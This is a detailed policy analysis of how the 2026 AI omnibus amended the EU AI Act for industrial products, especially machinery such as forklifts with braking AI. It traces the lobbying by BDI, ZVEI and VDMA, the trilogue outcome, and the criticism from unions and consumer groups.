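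ZVEI gives no source for its claim that the current system would cost €30 billion over five years. The closest match is an industry article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but ZVEI may have taken the number from elsewhere. DIGITALEUROPE, which is on ZVEI's side of the argument, put the cost of complying with the AI Act at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is about €16.5 billion over five years, little more than half of ZVEI's total.

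The survey figure is weaker still. In *From engineering excellence to smart manufacturing*, ZVEI's chief executive, Weber (2026), wrote that one in three German industrial companies using industrial AI saw EU rules as a serious obstacle, and that 42 percent were considering investing outside the EU as a result. He named no survey and did not make clear whether the 42 percent was a share of all companies using industrial AI or of the third that saw the rules as a serious obstacle, which would be about 14 percent of all users. Either way, these companies were only considering investing outside the EU and had not yet decided to.

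In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) drew on 15 interviews from autumn 2025 and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. They found that companies struggled with overlapping EU laws, such as the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, more than with the AI Act itself. Many companies welcomed common European rules. The forklift maker Jungheinrich wanted legal limits on the misuse of AI, but complained about having to write and update 20 or 50 documents.

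The researchers chose participants to get a range of views, so the study cannot show how common each problem is. It partly supports the associations' position. It recommends more sector-specific rules to prevent double regulation, and some companies said they avoided high-risk AI. But several participants warned against reopening the law and asked for clear guidance instead. Robert Kilian, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote the study behind the €600,000 figure.

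### Parliament's vote and Merz's promise

On 12 March 2026, 48 associations published the joint statement that contains the cost figures. They asked for a separate decision on the dates and for the move of Section A products to Section B. BDI, ZVEI and several European machinery associations signed, but VDMA did not. The next day, the member states' ambassadors agreed their negotiating position, which did not include the move.

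Parliament sided with the associations. On 26 March (one Council note gives 25 March) it adopted a position that deleted Section A and moved all its laws to Section B. The position also set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). The trilogue began the same day.

The associations then won the support of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. He promised at the opening of the Hannover Messe industrial fair on 19 April to push for lighter EU rules and, where possible, "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", as Rinke and Burger reported in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. The Federal Chancellery's English summary, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), covers his remarks on the benefits of AI but omits the promise.

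Of the three presidents in heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, only ZVEI's Gunther Kegel spoke about the AI Act, calling before the fair for more industry-friendly AI rules. VDMA's Bertram Kawlath asked for structural reforms in place of short-term crisis management, and BDI's Peter Leibinger called the government's announcements so far "disappointing, timid". In a VDMA statement on the trilogue, the association's deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, said Merz's call came at exactly the right time and described the omnibus as the last chance to make the Act suitable for smaller companies.

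### The member states resist

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, had already found no support for the merger. Two days before Merz spoke, it warned in the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) that machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices would largely escape the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". The document offered Parliament a package of smaller changes. The ambassadors discussed the offer on 22 April and almost unanimously opposed moving all or even some of the laws, despite Merz's promise.

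On the same day, VDMA sent its comments on the package to the German labour and economy ministries. It insisted on moving "at least" the Machinery Regulation. Without a substantial simplification, it preferred to keep the original provisions, because a halfway solution might cause more confusion than it removed. This position fits poorly with Rauen's description of the omnibus as a last chance. VDMA did not say whether it would give up the delay along with the other changes.

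In case the move failed, VDMA proposed edits to the package. The presidency wanted to let the Commission switch off particular AI requirements where a product law gave equal or better protection, using implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Council can hardly stop. VDMA preferred a general rule, modelled on one in the Machinery Regulation, under which the AI Act would not apply to a product to the extent that a more specific law covered the same risks. Manufacturers would not have had to wait for the Commission. But VDMA's text did not require equal protection, and companies and authorities would have had to work out when a risk was "covered".

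VDMA also wanted to narrow the term "safety component". Under its wording, a part would have a safety function if it was meant to prevent or reduce risks to people and was "not necessary in order for that product to function", or if normal components could replace it. The forklift's braking AI would still qualify because the truck can drive without it, but a network that both steers a driverless truck and avoids people might not, since the truck needs it to work.

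That network would probably remain a safety component anyway, because VDMA kept the second half of the definition, which covers any part whose failure endangers people, and the "or" between the two halves. ZVEI had tried to remove that "or" in 2021. Because of the "or", the amended definition would still have differed from the one in the Machinery Regulation, although VDMA said its addition would match that regulation.

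### The failed trilogue and Option D

The second round of negotiations took place on 28 April and ended without agreement after 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). The presidency had enlarged its package to six parts, which the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) sets out:

- The Commission could limit AI requirements that a product law already matched.
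- It would have to publish guidelines on combining the procedures by 1 August 2027.
- Manufacturers could ignore risks that an AI system plainly does not pose.
- High-risk AI in a product would not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body.
- The Commission would request standards that help companies comply with both laws together.
- A narrower definition would exclude AI used only for convenience, optimisation or quality control, unless its failure could endanger people.

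Much of this addressed complaints the associations had made for years. The last part also dealt with the radio problem ZVEI had raised in 2021, because an outside assessment required only for a product's use of the radio spectrum would no longer count.

According to the presidency, Parliament briefly seemed ready to accept the offer, then called it insufficient. Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise, as Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported. The two sides had already agreed on the new dates, but these could not take effect without a deal on the whole package. Operators of the uses listed in Annex III therefore still faced the August 2026 deadline, as IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* warned. Makers of AI-equipped machines had until August 2027.

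Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the opponents of Parliament's plan, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. At a meeting on 30 April, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his country wanted simplification but not deregulation. The German state secretary Markus Richter recommended moving industrial regulation out of Section A and leaving the rest there. This was closer to VDMA's minimum than to the full merger that BDI and ZVEI wanted.

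That day the presidency asked the member states how much further they would go. Option A was the six-part package alone. Options B and C added a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission's decisions on overlaps and let those decisions cover more duties, such as quality management. Option D was to move the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

In *Industrial AI in the AI Omnibus* (5 May 2026), ZVEI still preferred Parliament's approach but named Option D as the least it would accept. It did not specify which version of Option D it meant. The presidency's version of 17 April included the package, a further limit on which risks count, and the transfer of "some sectoral laws", with machinery as an example. The later version covered only machinery. If ZVEI meant the later version, its minimum left out radio equipment and medical devices, although it represents companies that make both and had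 called both especially important for the merger.

| Association | Laws it wanted to move to Section B | If that failed |
|---|---|---|
| BDI (23 February) | All of Section A | No fallback in its paper |
| VDMA (22 April) | At least the Machinery Regulation | An edited version of the presidency's package, or the 2024 text in place of a halfway solution |
| ZVEI (30 April and 5 May) | All of Section A | Option D |

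Moving machinery was thus the only change that all three supported and that a German government representative had publicly recommended. It was still on the presidency's list of options when negotiators met again on 6 May, and they reached a deal the next day.

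## May to December 2026: what the amended law gave industry and what is disputed

Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. They moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and left the other product laws where they were. KAN (2026), a German occupational-safety body, wrote in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

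Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III would have started. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the high-risk rules for AI in products start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start depending on its decision about standards, but the regulation removed that condition.

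### The machinery rules the Commission must write

Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few parts of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in a machine: Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk; the new Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which contain changes to other laws, transitional rules and reviews. The Act's technical requirements and organisational duties no longer bind the machine's maker directly.

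The Commission must reintroduce most of the AI Act's obligations for machinery through machinery law. The omnibus requires it to add rules, by delegated act, to the Machinery Regulation's list of health and safety requirements. These rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and four organisational duties: quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. For cars, the Commission need only take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules.

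This is stricter than VDMA wanted. In its April comments, VDMA asked lawmakers not to add any wording on changes to the essential health and safety requirements.

However, the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which sets out the duties of businesses that use high-risk AI. Among other things, it requires employers to tell workers before putting such a system into use. Since Article 26 no longer covers AI safety components in machinery, warehouse operators will not have to tell workers about a forklift's braking AI unless another law requires it.

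The timetable could also leave manufacturers almost no time to adapt to the final text. Parliament and Council have two months to object to the delegated act and can extend that period by another two. The Commission could therefore send them the act as late as the start of June 2028 and still meet the deadline. If the Commission misses the deadline, nothing in the omnibus makes the AI Act's own requirements apply to machines in the meantime.

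### What applies until then

From 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, safety components with self-evolving machine learning must be assessed by a notified body, whatever happens to the AI Act. Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and to also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

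Until there are AI standards for machinery, the omnibus also lets a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards rely on them to show that its high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, presents this as a solution for the period before the delegated act. But the clause only creates a presumption that a system meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI, and the Commission has yet to write most of those requirements. The clause will be more useful after the delegated act, if the machinery standards are late.

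### The forklift under the amended law

The electric forklift that goes on sale in late 2027 has a camera system that recognises people and brakes. If the system's AI is "self-evolving", the system is still high-risk, because its purpose is to protect people and the Machinery Regulation still requires a notified body to assess it, although what that body must check has changed.

| Braking AI, treated as self-evolving | 2024 text, late 2027 | Amended law, late 2027 | Amended law, from 2 August 2028 |
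|---|---|---|---|
| Status | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Outside check | Notified body | Notified body | Notified body |
| Requirements | Machinery Regulation and Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act | Machinery Regulation as it stands | Machinery Regulation with the Commission's AI requirements |
| Quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports | Required by the AI Act | Not required by the AI Act | Required by the Machinery Regulation, in the form the Commission chooses |

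The last column is correct only if the Commission is on time. It also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the omnibus does not define either. The delegated act will cover only AI that Article 6(1) classes as high-risk. If "self-evolving" excludes networks that the manufacturer freezes before sale, a frozen braking network will not have to meet the new machinery requirements in 2028, just as it would not have had to meet those of the AI Act.

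The truck's other program predicts when a bearing will need replacing. Under Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience or quality control is now not a safety component, so the program's ordinary use is clearly outside the high-risk rules. If the maker relies on it to detect worn brakes, it becomes a safety component under Article 6(1b), because a failure would endanger people. Even then, it would be high-risk only if machinery law also required an outside assessment.

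Article 3(14) now defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to recital 7, the provider determines that purpose, which gives manufacturers some influence over the first half of the definition. But they cannot avoid the second half by calling a dangerous component a convenience feature.

### The products left in Section A

Eleven product laws remain in Section A, including those on radio equipment, medical devices, lifts and toys. Manufacturers covered by these laws got most of what the Council presidency had offered in April. The exception is the proposal to let them ignore risks that an AI system plainly does not pose. The omnibus leaves Article 9, on risk management, unchanged.

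Article 2(13) is now the most important part of the offer. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular AI Act duties where a Section A law gives equal or better protection. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. It is unclear how much this will help, because TÜV AI.Lab had found that 11 of the 12 Section A laws contain no AI-specific requirements. The exception was presumably machinery law, which has now left Section A. The Commission may therefore find overlaps mainly in general duties, such as risk management and documentation.

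The new text on conformity assessment is hard to interpret. Article 43(3) now provides that high-risk AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. But the same paragraph still allows manufacturers to self-assess on the basis of harmonised standards only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. VDMA had proposed loosening this condition to admit "other recognised means". ZVEI's earlier complaint about radio equipment still applies as long as AI standards are missing.

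The amended law also made it simpler for notified bodies to assess AI. Those already authorised under a Section A law may do so under certain conditions, but must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start.

### Demands and results

BDI restated and extended its demands on 10 March. *Digital Fitness Check* (Dose, Halada, Heckler and Khubbeeva, 2026) sets out what BDI wanted from the omnibus and from the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. The table compares the main demands of all three associations with the omnibus. Article numbers refer to the amended AI Act unless the table names another law.

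| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer delay | BDI: 24 months; ZVEI: 24 months after publication of the standards | 16 months for listed uses, 12 for products (Article 113) |
| Separate vote on the dates | BDI and ZVEI | No |
| Move all of Section A to Section B | BDI and ZVEI; VDMA called it the "most elegant way" | No; 11 laws stay |
| Move machinery to Section B | VDMA as a minimum; ZVEI through Option D; BDI as part of the full merger | Yes (Annex I) |
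| Sector rules never stricter than the AI Act | BDI and ZVEI | No explicit limit; protection for machinery must be "consistent" with the Act |
| No added wording on essential health and safety requirements | VDMA | No; the Commission must add AI requirements (Article 8, Machinery Regulation) |
| Narrower "safety component" | ZVEI: only parts with a safety function whose failure endangers people; VDMA: a narrower "safety function" | Partly; new exclusions, but "or" and "property" stay (Articles 3(14), 6(1a) and 6(1b)) |
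| Delegated instead of implementing acts on overlaps | VDMA | Yes (Article 2(13)) |
| Stop radio law from making unrelated AI high-risk | ZVEI | Yes, if the outside assessment concerns only risks other than health and safety (Article 6(1c)) |
| Adaptivity as an essential feature of AI | BDI | No; the definition is unchanged |
| No wait for a regulator before treating a listed system as not high-risk | BDI, in 2023 | Already met in 2024; registration stays, with two fewer items to submit (Annex VIII) |
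| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | BDI | No; users may reuse parts of a data-protection assessment (Article 27) |

The last two rows matter little to machine makers.

BDI also wanted clearer protection for existing product models. Recital 39 now explains that once a manufacturer has sold one unit before the high-risk rules start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. BDI had asked lawmakers to put this into the articles, since recitals do not bind, but they left it in the recital. For machines, the delegated act will probably have to settle whether existing models are protected, because the AI requirements for machines will come from machinery law.

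### How industry reacted

BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* welcomed the new dates and the "concrete relief for industry". It said several changes directly reflected industry's input, but warned that companies in many sectors still faced overlapping rules. BDI also wrote, wrongly, that AI under the Machinery Regulation would "no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". Classification was never automatic, because Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and that article still applies to AI in machines. The omnibus changed the obligations that follow from classification.

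According to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026), business unanimously welcomed the delay, but industry associations wanted more changes for industrial AI. Bitkom (2026), the German digital association, called the deal a good signal for production and mechanical engineering but said it fell short of what was possible.

DIGITALEUROPE objected that medical devices had stayed in Section A, although the Commission had proposed in December to move them. ZVEI had a similar interest and had called medical devices and radio equipment especially important for the merger. Its register entry of 5 June still contained the demand that products already under EU product rules leave the AI Act's scope. The entry does not mention medical devices or radio equipment, and the demand dates from July 2025, so it is weak evidence of how ZVEI judged the deal.

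VDMA had obtained the move it called its minimum, but also the requirements it had opposed. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) cited the magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, which noted palpable relief in the wider industry but asked whether the deal was a breakthrough or only the end of a convenient excuse.

DIGITALEUROPE estimated that a typical smaller manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the text because it includes compliance work that the delegated act will partly bring back. DIGITALEUROPE also credited the deal with ending double conformity assessment, which the 2024 text had not required.

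### A gap until 2028

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation argue that the omnibus leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until the Commission has written replacements. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself failed.

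VDMA had answered this kind of criticism before the deal. In its statement on the trilogue, deputy executive director Hartmut Rauen said the EU could simplify the rules without creating loopholes, because machine safety law was already strict and covered the use of AI.

Both sides have a point. From January 2027, machinery law will require some safety software to record its decisions, so the forklift in the example might well have a record. But machinery law has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, so nobody would have to check whether the forklift's training data included enough people stepping out from behind boxes.

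Ståhl and Romani are less convincing when they blame the gap on the move to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply to any product, and under the omnibus they would not have applied to machines before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The general delay therefore explains the missing year. The move adds a separate risk that the Commission will be late or write weaker rules.

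They also warn that standards cannot replace law, and the text supports them on this. A standard can help a manufacturer show that it meets a requirement, but it cannot create the requirement. ZVEI replied to critics of Section B that the section changes only how the duties reach manufacturers. For machinery, this will be true once the delegated act applies, if the Commission carries over the substance of the duties.

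### Uneven protection and later exemptions

IndustriAll Europe called the deal "a dangerous turning point" and predicted fragmented enforcement and an uneven playing field across Europe. The future requirements will be the same in every member state, because the Machinery Regulation applies directly. But penalties will depend on each country's rules for breaches of machinery law, because the AI Act's article on fines does not cover high-risk AI in Section B products. A lift and a forklift with similar AI could also face different requirements if the delegated act departs from the AI Act.

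The federation also objected to the narrower definition of a safety component, though the definition still covers AI whose failure would endanger people. It expressed concern about protective equipment, which stays in Section A, where the high-risk rules apply directly.

The European consumer organisation BEUC feared that machines would escape AI oversight and that people could be hurt when the machines failed. It also warned that the Commission could exempt more AI systems without new legislation (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

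For machines, Rauen's reply to the unions also applies here, and machinery authorities will keep supervising these products. Article 2(13) gives the Commission less power than BEUC's description suggests. The Commission can use it to limit particular duties but not to move another product law to Section B, and either Parliament or the Council can block each act. But whether protection is "equivalent" is a matter of judgement, and the Commission makes the first assessment.

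### Lobbying since the deal

By August the Commission had begun work on the machinery rules, according to Ståhl and Romani, who urged it to finish well before the deadline and to publish a timetable with milestones. IndustriAll Europe said it would follow the work on standards and the committee procedures, where it expected many decisive choices to be made. BDI also planned to stay involved as the Commission specified the new provisions.

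BDI can also seek changes for the products left in Section A through the Commission's digital fitness check, a review of how EU digital laws work together. After the deal, BDI cited the review as a way to reduce unnecessary burdens. BDI's paper *Digital Fitness Check* had already asked the Commission to use the review to write the high-risk requirements for all Section A products into their sector laws. That demand remains largely unmet.

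The same paper opposes new labour legislation on AI, such as the planned Quality Jobs Act, on the grounds that the AI Act and other laws already protect workers. This argument fits poorly with BDI's wish to move products to Section B. The AI Act's duties for employers that use high-risk AI no longer cover safety components in machinery, so the Act is a weaker argument against new labour law than it was in March.

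In its position paper on industrial AI, VDMA asks for an innovation-friendly implementation of the AI Act and a coordinated German and European robotics strategy. It regards humanoid robots as a particularly promising field, according to Metrology News' *Laying the Groundwork for Industrial AI Leadership in Europe*. Humanoid robots that learn and work near people are likely to test the new machinery rules, because their safety functions may depend on self-evolving AI.

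Rhein-Zeitung's *Industrie drängt auf Tempo bei Reformen* (2026) reported that BDI pressed for faster reforms in late November and presented AI as an opportunity for industry. On 30 November, Bitkom welcomed an EU draft strategy for AI in industry and asked for concrete steps to carry it out, though a strategy cannot change the AI Act's requirements. For products, the Commission has until August 2027 to publish its guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law and to adopt the delegated acts on overlapping duties.
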